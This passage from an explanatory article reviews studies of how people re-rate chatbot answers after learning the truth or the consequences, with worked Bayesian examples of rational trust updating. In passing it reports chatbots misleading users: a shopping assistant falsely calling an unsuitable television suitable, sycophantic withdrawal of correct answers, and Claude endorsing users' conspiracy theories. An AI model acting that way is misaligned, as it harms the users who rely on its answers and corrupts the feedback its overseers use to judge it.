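The reported significance levels are unreliable because Amaro and colleagues compared the groups with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which requires paired scores, such as two from the same person. The groups contained different people, and sometimes different numbers of people, so the scores had no natural pairs. A suitable test would very probably still find the gap in trust between the early-error group and the control group, which is more than one standard deviation. The control group is also an imperfect comparison because it did only one set of tasks, while the others did two.

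Other research suggests that people do notice late errors if there are enough of them. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), people rated their trust in an AI system after every five trials. For some, the system started out accurate and got worse. Of the 28 people in that group who had experience of the subject, 21 said their trust started high and then dropped. Amaro and colleagues' students, by contrast, saw only a few wrong answers in a session of at most 25 minutes.

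Amaro and colleagues came closest to a re-rating study with 17 students who had used ChatGPT before, rated it at the beginning, and then encountered its errors in the experiment. Their median satisfaction fell from 9 to 7, a statistically significant drop. Their median trust fell from 5 to 4.5, which could be due to chance. The signed-rank test was appropriate here because each student had given two scores.

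But the two scores covered different experiences. The students first rated their past experience of ChatGPT, which might have included months of help with essays and code. They rated it again after a short session with questions chosen to make it fail. A fall from 9 to 7 may show that the session went worse than usual, even if no student changed their mind about an earlier answer.

The trust questionnaire may also have understated the change, because only one of its five statements was about trusting ChatGPT's results. The others included "I know my data will be protected with ChatGPT", which students had no reason to answer differently after learning that the aquarium held 15 neons.

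### Search results are not a reveal

People can also reconsider an answer after seeing evidence about it, without being told the truth. Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, had 15 people judge ChatGPT's answers to 30 true-or-false questions about Alzheimer's disease. Two of the answers were wrong. People first judged the answers using only what they knew, then judged them again with ten Google results beside each one. They could call an answer correct or incorrect, or say they weren't sure.

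After seeing the search results, people accepted more of the right answers, an average of 21.7 out of 28 compared with 19.6 before. They also accepted more of the wrong answers, an average of 1.47 out of 2 compared with 1 before, though this increase just missed statistical significance. Across the whole group, people accepted wrong answers 22 times out of 30, up from 15.

Many of them were unsure at first. Only three people initially rejected ChatGPT's false claim that people have, in rare cases, recovered from Alzheimer's, and nobody rejected its false claim that tremor is common in the disease. Since people accepted only half of the wrong answers at that stage, most of the remaining judgments must have been "I'm not sure", which Huang and Hong counted as not accepting the answer. The search results seem to have turned some of that reasonable doubt into belief. The results on tremor mentioned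 the symptoms of Parkinson's disease but did not clearly distinguish them from those of Alzheimer's, so a hurried reader could easily take the results as confirmation.

People who clicked on more links accepted fewer wrong answers, although they may already have been more careful. Everyone first judged the answers without search results, so some of the change may come from seeing the same answers twice. With two wrong answers and 15 people, a few judgments could change the result.

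Huang and Hong gave people search results instead of telling them that tremor is not a common symptom of Alzheimer's. The second judgments therefore measured whether people could find the truth, which also depends on their patience and on what Google returned, rather than how they respond to being told it. The California tenant did get a reveal, from an official guide. If she had instead read a forum thread in which strangers argued for three different deadlines, she would have had only evidence, and she might still have believed the 60-day figure.

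People's existing opinions of chatbots also affect how they use evidence. On the questions that Yazan and colleagues' chatbot got wrong, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the correct answer. Consulting other AI tools was not clearly linked to better answers on these questions.

In the experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers came with citations, even if the citations were chosen at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. They may have discovered that the sources were irrelevant, or checked because they were already suspicious.

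### Who delivers the correction

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people learned from the survey that the chatbot was wrong. In ordinary use, they may learn this from a website, another adviser or the chatbot itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) tested whether the source affects what people think of the chatbot afterwards.

In one study, 120 people talked for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and told them its favourite cuisine was Italian. During the conversation, Drew made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. People rated their belief in the claim on a 7-point scale and chatted a little longer. One group then got a correction from Drew, another from a web page, and a third from an expert chatbot called Dr Kerry. Afterwards, everyone rated their belief again.

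| Who corrected the error | Average fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Dr Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |

The three corrections reduced the false belief by about the same amount, and the differences between them could be due to chance. But people rated the chatbot, Drew, higher when it corrected itself than when the correction came from another source, by about 0.8 points for trustworthiness and slightly less for expertise.

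Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility, a stronger claim than their data support. People rated Drew's trustworthiness and expertise only after the correction, and no group talked to a version of Drew that made no mistake. Drew may have lost credibility in all three groups, but less when it corrected itself. The reported statistics also imply that the analysis covered only 102 of the 120 people.

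Part of the difference may be reasonable. A chatbot that notices its own mistake shows an ability that one corrected by a web page does not, and several people took the correction as a sign of honesty. Others read too much into the correction. One person said that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", although the researchers had planned both the mistake and the correction. In the group that heard from Dr Kerry, someone decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie", but Drew's small talk had followed the same design in both groups.

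People who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew delivered the correction. This is a correlation, and people who share more may differ in other ways. A user who feels close to a chatbot may be more willing to accept its corrections, and presumably its mistakes too.

Self-correction is good evidence of reliability only if the chatbot corrects its wrong answers and keeps its right ones. A sycophantic assistant that withdraws any answer the user questions would look equally honest whenever the user was right. Sen and Lee's participants saw Drew correct one real mistake, so they could not tell whether it would also have apologised for a true statement.

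## How do ratings change when people see the consequences of following the advice?

Most people in the studies described so far had not acted on an answer when they learned it was wrong. Liang and colleagues set up a mock shop where people used a chatbot's advice to decide what to buy before they learned the outcome.

The experiment compared two chatbots, both built from the language model Llama-3-8B. Liang and colleagues had trained one on immediate feedback, which customers gave at the end of a conversation, and the other on hindsight feedback, which customers gave after seeing how the purchase turned out. Another language model played these customers. The 200 people in the experiment only tested the finished chatbots.

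### The shopping experiment

These people lived in the United States and signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person got one of ten shopping scenarios and one of the two chatbots, so ten people saw each combination. The experiment then went as follows:

1. The person saw three products with hidden features and received a requirement, such as a television that plays 3D films.
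2. They could ask the chatbot about the required feature, ask about the price, or go straight to a decision. The researchers had generated the chatbot's replies in advance. In a second round, people could ask whatever they had skipped.
3. They bought one of the products or left with nothing.
4. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.
5. Buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. People who had bought nothing got no new information.
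6. Everyone gave a second rating, this time of their long-term satisfaction.
7. Buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

In one published example, a simulated customer wanted to play 3D films and could choose between televisions at $1,807, $1,475 and $953. The chatbots' product information listed 3D playback for the two more expensive ones and didn't specify whether the cheapest had it. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that all three could play 3D films, and the customer bought the cheapest. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that the feature was unspecified for the cheapest and recommended the $1,475 one.

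Liang and colleagues measured how good each decision was with a "true utility" that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The $1,475 television would score 1, and the $1,807 one would score 1,475 / 1,807, or about 0.82.

The table shows the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

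| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 (0.94) | 3.69 (1.05) |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 (1.55) | 3.71 (1.10) |
| Average rating shift | −1.09 | +0.02 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 (0.87) | 0.43 (0.60) |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, although one led them to much worse purchases. A developer with only these immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that led to better purchases.

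The utility scores can be used to estimate how many people bought an unsuitable product. Subtracting each person's score from its square and halving the result gives 1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase or the cheapest suitable product, and slightly less than 0 for a more expensive suitable one. The average is therefore a minimum for the share of people who bought something unsuitable. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, it is (0.78 + 0.16) / 2, or 47%. Allowing for people who overpaid, the true share is between about 47% and 52%, compared with between about 6% and 15% for the other chatbot.

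This also explains why the standard deviation of the first chatbot's ratings rose from 0.94 to 1.55 after the reveal. Before the reveal, most customers had had a similar, helpful-sounding conversation. Afterwards, about half knew they had bought the wrong thing. If only those people changed their ratings, they lowered them by a little over 2 points on average. The overall average of 2.65 would then fall between the ratings of a satisfied group and a very dissatisfied one, and few people in either group would have given a rating close to it.

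Regret doesn't match unsuitable purchases exactly. Among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback, 23% returned their product, but at most about 15% can have bought an unsuitable one. Some people seem to have returned a product that met the requirement, perhaps because they thought it cost too much.

Liang and colleagues also found that people who made better purchases had given higher immediate ratings to the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback. The reported significance level implies a correlation of about 0.34 among 100 people, so differences in utility accounted for roughly 12% of the variation in ratings. The correlation was not significant for the other chatbot. This makes sense if that chatbot often called unsuitable products suitable, because customers who had not yet discovered the problem would rate it as highly as everyone else.

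### How much of the fall was justified?

In the television example, a buyer who learns that the cheap set can't play 3D films has good reason to lower her rating, because the chatbot made a false claim about the one feature she asked about. Liang and colleagues asked simulated customers to rate their satisfaction, and the instructions for a score of 1 included "misleading or incorrect information". Anyone who understood the scale that way should drop to 1 after learning that a claim was false, even if the television mattered little to them.

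But the same buyer also ended up with the wrong television, and she may be marking the chatbot down for that. False advice and bad purchases mostly went together in this shop, so we can't tell how much of the average fall of 1.09 points was justified updating and how much was outcome bias. Separating the two would require some customers who got accurate advice and were still disappointed.

The opposite case probably did occur. If the chatbot says that all three televisions play 3D films and the customer buys the one at $1,475, she learns that hers is suitable. She never learns that the chatbot was wrong about the cheapest one, so her hindsight rating can stay high.

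A customer can also overpay without finding out. In another conversation with a simulated customer, an older model trained on hindsight feedback recommended a $950 dishwasher as the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 one had them too. The customer bought the $950 one, which met the requirement. The purchase scores only 0.81 by the researchers' formula, but a customer who learns only about the chosen product has no reason to complain.

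People who didn't buy anything learned nothing from the reveal, so any change in their ratings must have had another cause, such as being asked again or the new wording about long-term satisfaction. Reporting their change separately would have shown roughly how large those effects were, though people who decide not to buy may differ from those who do. Including them in the average also makes the fall in buyers' ratings look smaller than it was.

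The consequences were mild because participants didn't spend their own money or take a television home. They received $1.10 for about five minutes. Real buyers might be angrier after losing $953. But they might also find that they rarely watch 3D films and like the television anyway, whereas participants had to treat the 3D requirement as absolute.

In their statistical tests, Liang and colleagues don't seem to have compared each person's second rating with their first. They describe comparing "Group 1" with "Group 2", even where the same people gave both sets of ratings. Their reported p-values are almost exactly what you get by treating the ratings as coming from two separate groups of 100. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.) This hardly matters for the fall from 3.74 to 2.65, which is far too large to be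 due to chance on any reasonable test.

It matters more for the other chatbot, where the ratings barely changed and the p-value was 0.90. Liang and colleagues conclude that the decline is "likely no longer present", but a high p-value means only that the test found no clear evidence of a change. If the ratings are treated as separate groups, the results are compatible with an average shift anywhere from about −0.28 to +0.32. A paired test would probably have narrowed this range. Even if the average shift were exactly zero, some people's ratings could have risen while others' fell.

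It is still safe to say that ratings fell much more for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, since the two shifts differ by more than a full point. How far this extends beyond the ten scenarios is less certain, because the replies were fixed in advance and so the 100 people who used each chatbot responded to variations on about ten conversations.

### Personal advice, two to three weeks later

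When people take advice about their own lives rather than in a mock shop, researchers have to wait to see the consequences. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

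Right after the conversation, people rated it and said whether they intended to follow the advice. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them answered further questions, including whether they had followed the advice and whether it had made them feel better.

Among people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

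People who had said they intended to follow the advice were more likely to do so, as were those who had found it surprising. Once Luettgau and colleagues accounted for these two answers, ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not clearly help predict who would follow it.

When asked later whether the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it scored about one point higher on a 5-point scale than people who had not. But the gap was the same size in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. Compared with the control group, people with personal problems felt slightly worse right after the conversation and no better at the follow-up.

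Hindsight ratings in real life can be misleading. Without the control group, a developer could easily have concluded that the chatbot's personal advice was helping people. People who follow advice may be more motivated to change something, or more inclined to give researchers the answers they seem to want. The question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" is also a problem, because people who had not followed any advice answered it too, and it is hard to know what they meant.

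In Luettgau and colleagues' experiment, people first judged the advice and later reported how following it had made them feel. This is close to re-rating, but the two questions differ, so subtracting one answer from the other would not show how much their ratings changed. The researchers could have measured that change by showing people the conversation again and repeating the original questions.

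The experiment also didn't show how people judge bad advice after following it. A separate model screened every reply, and the system replaced any flagged as harmful before people saw them. The researchers checked the flagged replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of all replies might have been harmful.

### People who regretted acting on Claude's advice

Sharma and colleagues studied existing conversations with Claude, so they could look at cases that an experiment would have to prevent. These were conversations that might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. To see how users felt about such conversations, they had a Claude model classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

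Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that people had actually acted against their own values or adopted moral judgments that weren't theirs. It was still above average when there were signs that they had come to believe something false.

Each conversation had only one rating, so the ratings can't show whether people liked the advice, acted on it and then changed their minds. The regretted conversations were a subset of the risky ones, and there is no record of how those users would have rated the advice before they acted on it. The low ratings are also partly a product of the method, because selecting conversations in which people express regret will produce a group with low ratings. One of the main signs that someone had acted against their values was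 that they said so, for example by telling Claude "it wasn't me" after sending a message it had drafted.

The high ratings from people with false beliefs have a similar problem, because grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" were among the signs used to identify that someone had adopted a belief. Sharma and colleagues describe some such people in a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations. After Claude supported their conspiracy theories, people cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages and ended relationships. Some lost money or became isolated. Most kept believing the theory.

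Serious consequences therefore don't always show people that the advice was bad. Buyers in the mock shop got explicit feedback on whether their product was suitable. Someone who has broken off contact with his brother over an imaginary plot gets no such feedback, and he may take the brother's anger as further proof of the plot. His hindsight rating could be as high as his immediate one, or higher.

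The researchers found signs that people had come to believe something false in only about 1 in 2,000 conversations, and signs that they had acted in ways they regretted in about 1 in 5,500. They think these figures are probably underestimates, partly because they could see only one conversation at a time.

### Asking people again about their own conversations

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, propose collecting ratings in everyday life, both before and after people use an answer. They argue that developers should treat a person's opinion of an answer as something that can change with use. To try this out, they built BITE, a browser extension that works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

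Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for affordable places to visit. The extension recognises travel as one of its nine topics, which also include shopping, homework, restaurants and relationships. It opens a small window that prompts the person to rate the answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy, clarity and trust. A few days later, a booking confirmation arrives in their Gmail. If the email is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, the extension shows the original question and answer and prompts the person to rate the answer again.

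The test for shared words requires the number of words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either, to be above 0.5. Two texts with 60 distinct words each would need to share more than 40. This is a demanding test for a chat and an email, but it can still fail because an unrelated email can share many words with a conversation. Gebreegziabher and colleagues stress that the email is only a prompt to reflect. It doesn't prove that the person acted on the answer or that the answer caused anything.

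Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. This is the only study of everyday use described here in which people re-rated the same answers.

| Rating | Rose | Fell | Average shift | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
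| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

All five ratings became less favourable on average, counting the rise in harmfulness as a change for the worse. Only the change in trust was statistically significant, with a p-value just below 0.05. If no rating had really changed and the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be about 23%.

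The p-values also don't fit the counts beside them. If 29 clarity ratings fell and none rose, applying the test that Gebreegziabher and colleagues name to those ratings would give a p-value far below one in a million. The test's usual approximation gives the reported 0.068 for only four changes, all in the same direction. Perhaps the researchers first averaged each participant's ratings. That would be sensible, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, but the tests would then have compared eight people at most.

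The interviews give a better idea of why people changed their minds. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and emailed it to her colleagues, "100%" sure that it was right. A colleague then embarrassed her by telling her that the policy had been repealed. She confirmed elsewhere that ChatGPT's answer was wrong and revised her rating.

Another participant cooked a recipe from a chatbot, found parts of it confusing, and had to look for help on YouTube. The meal was also smaller than she expected. She saw the consequences of following the advice, but she had not rated this conversation through the extension. A third participant raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several research papers for a school project.

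In other cases, little had happened between the two ratings. Homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations, and an email on the same subject may not show whether the chatbot's help was good. One participant said that the repeated questions had made her notice how often chatbots agreed with her, and she decided not to take all their praise seriously. Taking part in the study may itself have lowered her ratings.

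The study had no group that rated its conversations again after two days without any related event, so it couldn't measure how much ratings drift on their own. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people's later ratings were more accurate, reflected new expectations or resulted from hindsight bias. They suggest that future studies also measure how well the task turned out, as the utility score did in the mock shop.

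Collecting such ratings on a large scale would also require people to share more about their lives with researchers. The extension keeps a person's browsing history on their own computer and asks permission to share only the part between the two ratings. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three wanted finer control, such as approving individual web pages.

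## When should a rating change after the reveal, and by how much?

Whether a rating should change depends on what it measures. The same reveal may justify the lowest possible score for accuracy but only a small loss of trust in the assistant.

### Accuracy and satisfaction

Perceived accuracy is the simplest case, because once people know the truth, their rating should match it. Suppose the tenant is 80% sure that her landlord has 60 days to return her deposit. If she then reads the official guide and learns that this is wrong, her confidence in the answer should fall to 0%, a shift of −80 points. If the guide confirms the answer, her confidence should rise to 100%, a shift of +20 points.

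She should lower her confidence in the assistant's answer to zero only if she fully trusts the source. Suppose she reads the correction on a housing website she thinks is right 95% of the time. There is a 4% chance that the assistant is right and the website wrong (80% × 5%), and a 19% chance that the assistant is wrong and the website right (20% × 95%). Since the two disagree, one of these must be true, so her confidence should fall from 80% to 4 / (4 + 19), or about 17%.

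An answer can also be partly true. The wrong advice about snake plants in Warren and colleagues' experiment still gave the correct temperature range, so someone who knew the truth could reasonably have scored its accuracy above the minimum.

Satisfaction has no correct level, so the tenant who lost the new apartment despite correct advice may be less pleased with the help she got. She would be mistaken only if she took her disappointment as a sign that the answer was false or careless.

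### The quality of the advice

A score for how good an answer was, given what could be known at the time, should change only to the extent that the outcome is evidence of how good it was. The tenant who sued over the $900 cleaning charge scored the assistant's advice 6, then lowered the score to 2 after she lost her case. We can use invented numbers to illustrate how far her score should have fallen.

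Suppose that before the hearing the tenant thinks there is an 80% chance that the advice is sound. If it is, she has a 70% chance of winning. Otherwise, the assistant has misjudged her evidence and she has a 40% chance. Of 100 tenants in her position, 80 would have sound advice, and 24 of them would lose. The other 20 would have unsound advice, and 12 of them would lose. So 24 of the 36 losers, or 67%, would have had sound advice, and after losing she should lower her confidence in the advice from 80% to 67%.

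If she would give 7 to advice she knew was sound and 2 to advice she knew was unsound, her first score should be 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6. After the loss, the weights change to 67% and 33%, so her score should be about 5.3. The loss therefore justifies a fall of about 0.7 points, and the rest of her 4-point fall would be outcome bias. A win would have justified a rise of about 0.4 points.

Baron and Hershey explain that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the decision maker knew things that the person judging it doesn't, because the outcome gives a clue about them. The tenant can't see how the assistant weighed her photographs, so losing in court is slight evidence that it weighed them badly. If an experienced lawyer had already confirmed that she had a 70% chance of winning, the loss would give her almost no evidence about the advice.

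They compare this to drawing cards. Someone who knows nothing about the mix of red and black cards in a deck learns something about it from each card they draw. But someone who draws from an ordinary deck, replacing the card each time, learns nothing about the mix because they already know that half the cards are red.

Baron and Hershey think outcomes are most useful when the judge has little other information, especially if decision makers have a motive to mislead others about what they knew. An AI assistant may have no such motive, but if its training rewarded answers that people liked, its explanation of how it reached an answer could still make the answer look better supported than it was. Users who can't check the explanation have more reason to consider outcomes.

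They also distinguish judging a decision from punishing the person who made it. It can make sense to punish people more severely when the consequences are worse, even though bad luck doesn't make a decision bad. One reason is that it is usually hard to establish what someone knew, and serious harm is a clue to how negligent they were. Punishing by results may also set a clearer precedent.

In *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), Hershey and Baron criticised research that called judgment by outcomes a bias without establishing that it was one. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In the example above, the fallacy would be to reason that bad advice usually loses in court, the tenant lost, and so her advice was probably bad. Losing does raise the chance that her advice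 was unsound from 20% to 33%, but her advice was still probably sound, because two-thirds of the losers had sound advice.

Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without deciding whether those people are biased. That is true for research that only describes behaviour, but a developer deciding whether to believe a hindsight rating needs a standard to judge it by.

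### Trust in the assistant

The tenant's calculation used Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of an explanation by comparing how likely the new evidence would be under each possible explanation. The same rule shows how much one answer should change a person's trust in an assistant, if trust means their estimate of the chance that its next answer will be right.

Suppose an assistant is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). A user who doesn't know which kind she has should expect 75% of its answers to be right. If 100 good assistants and 100 poor ones each answer a question, the good ones give 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and the poor ones give 60 right and 40 wrong.

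- After a wrong answer, there is a 10 in 50 chance, or 20%, that the assistant is a good one. Its expected accuracy is 20% × 90% + 80% × 60% = 66%.
- After a right answer, there is a 90 in 150 chance, or 60%, that it is a good one. Its expected accuracy is 60% × 90% + 40% × 60% = 78%.

Trust should therefore fall by 9 points after a wrong answer and rise by 3 after a right one, even though the user has no bias against errors.

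How much her trust should change also depends on how much she already knows about the assistant, as the table shows.

| What the user believes beforehand | Expected accuracy | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is certainly the good assistant | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| It is equally likely to be good or poor | 75% | 78% | 66% |
| It has a 20% chance of being good | 66% | 68.2% | 61.8% |
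| It got 30 of 40 earlier answers right, and she uses that share as her estimate | 75% | 75.6% | 73.2% |

A user who is certain that she has the good assistant should keep her estimate of its accuracy at 90% whether its answer turns out right or wrong, because she already expects one answer in ten to be wrong. She should still mark a wrong answer as inaccurate.

There is a general formula for these shifts. Call the user's expected accuracy *m* and the variance of her beliefs about the assistant's accuracy *v*. The variance measures how unsure she is, and it is zero if she knows the accuracy exactly. Then:

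rise after a right answer = *v* / *m*

fall after a wrong answer = *v* / (1 − *m*)

In the example, the good and poor assistants are each 0.15 away from the average of 0.75, so *v* is 0.15² = 0.0225. The rise is 0.0225 / 0.75 = 0.03, and the fall is 0.0225 / 0.25 = 0.09. Dividing the fall by the rise gives *m* / (1 − *m*), the user's odds of a right answer before the reveal. Someone who expects 90% of answers to be right should lose nine times as much trust after an error as she gains after a right answer. Someone who expects 50% should gain and lose equal amounts, and someone who expects less than 50% should gain more than she loses.

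In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people change their beliefs more than Bayes' rule implies after weak evidence and less than it implies after strong evidence. They found this in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A single right answer is weak evidence about an assistant. In the example, a good assistant is only 1.5 times as likely as a poor one to give it. If people judge AI assistants the same way, they may change their minds too much after one answer and too little after a long record.

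### Why the expected shift is zero

A user with consistent beliefs can't expect a reveal to raise or lower her trust on average. If she expected her trust to be lower on average afterward, she would have reason to lower it now.

In the example, she expects a rise of 3 points with a probability of 75% and a fall of 9 points with a probability of 25%:

0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 9 = 0

To see why this holds in general, call her current trust *T*, her trust after a right answer *R* and her trust after a wrong answer *W*. If she thinks the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the chance that the assistant's next answer will be right is

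*T* = *p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *W*

Subtracting *T* from both sides gives

0 = *p* × (*R* − *T*) + (1 − *p*) × (*W* − *T*)

The two brackets are the changes in her rating if the answer turns out to be right and if it turns out to be wrong, so their average, weighted by her own probabilities, is zero. The same is true of perceived accuracy. For the tenant who was 80% sure, it had an 80% chance of rising by 20 points and a 20% chance of falling by 80, so the expected change was zero.

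Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the property to test whether people change their beliefs rationally, even when the researchers don't know what those people should have believed.

The zero-shift check can't detect every mistake. Suppose a user reacts twice as strongly as she should, so that her trust rises from 75% to 81% after a right answer and falls to 57% after a wrong one. Her expected shift is still 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 18 = 0. To detect her overreaction, researchers would need to know the correct size of the shifts or watch her for longer.

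Augenblick and Rabin compare how much a person's belief moves over a series of changes with how much their uncertainty falls. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the belief's probability *q*, and uncertainty as *q* × (1 − *q*), which is highest at 50% and zero when the person is certain. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

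Suppose a user's belief that she has the good assistant goes from 50% to 80% and back again. Each change adds 0.3² = 0.09 to her movement (the sum of her squared changes in belief), but she ends up as uncertain as she began. If she updates rationally and will eventually find out for sure which assistant she has, her total movement should average 0.25. She could exceed that by chance, but Augenblick and Rabin prove that movement of more than about 2.07 has at most a 5% probability. One person would therefore have to make 23 such changes to give strong evidence that she was overreacting. Researchers can detect smaller errors by combining many people's beliefs.

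The researchers applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that forecasts moved about 20% more than the forecasters' gain in certainty could justify. Forecasters who moved their forecasts a lot on one event tended to do so on others. Prices in a large sports betting market came close to passing the test after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

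These tests work well on probabilities because 0% and 100% have clear meanings. Augenblick and Rabin show that with other quantities, large swings can be rational if the person was uncertain enough at the start. Researchers therefore can't call a 1.4-point fall on a trust scale too large without knowing what the points meant to people and how unsure they were beforehand.

### Applying the check to published ratings

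Warren and colleagues don't report the expected shift, but their average trust shifts, +0.454 for right answers and −1.419 for wrong ones, are enough for a rough calculation. If *p* is the chance that people gave to the answer being right, the expected shift is zero when

*p* × 0.454 = (1 − *p*) × 1.419

This gives *p* = 1.419 / (0.454 + 1.419), or about 76%. We would therefore expect the large fall from unbiased people who believed that about three-quarters of such answers were right.

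The calculation assumes that the trust scale is evenly spaced, so that going from 4 to 3 means losing as much trust as going from 2 to 1. It also assumes that people had similar beliefs before the reveal, since the rise and the fall come from different people. If half had expected 60% of answers to be right and half had expected 90%, with everyone equally unsure about the chatbot, the method would give 82% instead of the true average of 75%.

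Nobody asked these people for a probability, so it is hard to know whether they expected 76%. The closest measure is their rating of the answer's accuracy, which averaged about 3.7 out of 5, or about 68% if 1 is treated as 0% and 5 as 100%. At 68%, a rise of 0.454 would justify a fall of about 0.94, so the actual fall of 1.419 would be about 50% too large. But this conversion is crude, because "mostly accurate" describes how much of an answer is true, not the chance that it is right. We therefore can't tell from the data whether these people's expectation was closer to 76% or 68%, and so whether they overreacted.

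People's overall impression of the chatbot rose by 0.427 when an answer proved right and fell by 1.848 when it proved wrong. These changes average to zero if about 81% of the answers are right, but the same group can't have expected both 76% and 81% to be right. A point may have meant different things on the two scales, or people's overall impression may have included annoyance at being misled, which is closer to satisfaction than to trust.

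### What an average fall shows

The expected shift is zero by the user's own probabilities, but the actual average depends on how many answers turn out to be right. For people with the same beliefs, it is

average shift = (actual share right − expected share right) × (rise + fall)

In the example with the good and poor assistants, the user expects 75% of answers to be right, and the rise after a right answer and the fall after a wrong one add up to 12 points. The average shift is zero if 75% of the answers in a study are right, −3 points if 50% are right, and +1.8 points if 90% are right.

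If ratings fall on average, the first ratings were therefore too high for the answers in the study, provided that people reacted to the reveal as they should. About half the answers in Warren and colleagues' experiment were wrong by design. If people expected 76% to be correct, the formula gives an average shift of (0.50 − 0.76) × 1.873, or about −0.49. People trusted those answers too much, but they may have been right about the answers they get in everyday use. To find out, researchers would have to sample ordinary answers instead of choosing how many should be wrong.

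In Liang and colleagues' mock shop, average satisfaction fell after the reveal for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback but barely changed for the one trained on hindsight feedback. If customers' first ratings were forecasts of their eventual satisfaction, they were far too optimistic about the first chatbot and about right, on average, about the second. But customers may instead have been rating how pleasant the conversation was, in which case there is no reason to expect the average shift to be zero.

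Trust can also fall on average when people overreact only to errors. Suppose the user in the example lost 15 points after a wrong answer instead of 9, but still gained 3 after a right one. Even if 75% of the answers were right, her trust would fall by 1.5 points on average. Her first rating would have been correct, and her hindsight ratings would be too low.

### Judging by results alone

Some people think a rating shouldn't separate good advice from good luck. In one of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 8 of 33 people either thought the outcome should count when they predicted a doctor's future competence or weren't sure. One person argued that when a life is at stake, "the outcome is the most vital thing". Another saw luck as a trait and took a good outcome as a sign that the doctor was lucky with decisions.

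A tenant who asks for help with a deposit wants her money back and may not care whether the advice was sound. If the question is how satisfied she is, she is entitled to answer based on whether she got the money back.

Results can also be a good measure of quality when there are enough of them. Suppose one assistant advises tenants to sue only when they have a 70% chance of winning, while another misjudges the evidence and advises tenants to sue with a 40% chance. After 100 cases each, the first would have about 30 more wins, far too many to be explained by luck. A rater could tell which gave better advice without reading the assistants' reasoning, unless one had received harder cases.

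But the tenant has only one result, and her most practical question is whether to use the assistant again. Before the hearing, she should have put her chance of winning on its advice at 64%, given an 80% chance that the advice was sound. If its advice in a second, similar case would be of the same quality, losing the first should lower her estimated chance of winning the second only to 60%. Even if she cares only about winning, one loss gives her little reason to switch to another assistant.

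## How strongly do outcomes distort judgments of a decision or an adviser?

The tenant who lost in small claims court cut her score for the assistant's advice by 4 points, although the loss justified a cut of only about 0.7. Those numbers were invented, but psychologists and economists have measured how harshly real people judge a reasonable decision that ends badly. Most of their experiments concern human decisions about surgery or money.

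### The same decision with two endings

Baron and Hershey gave students all the relevant information the decision maker had, including the odds, so the outcome was not fair evidence of how good the decision was.

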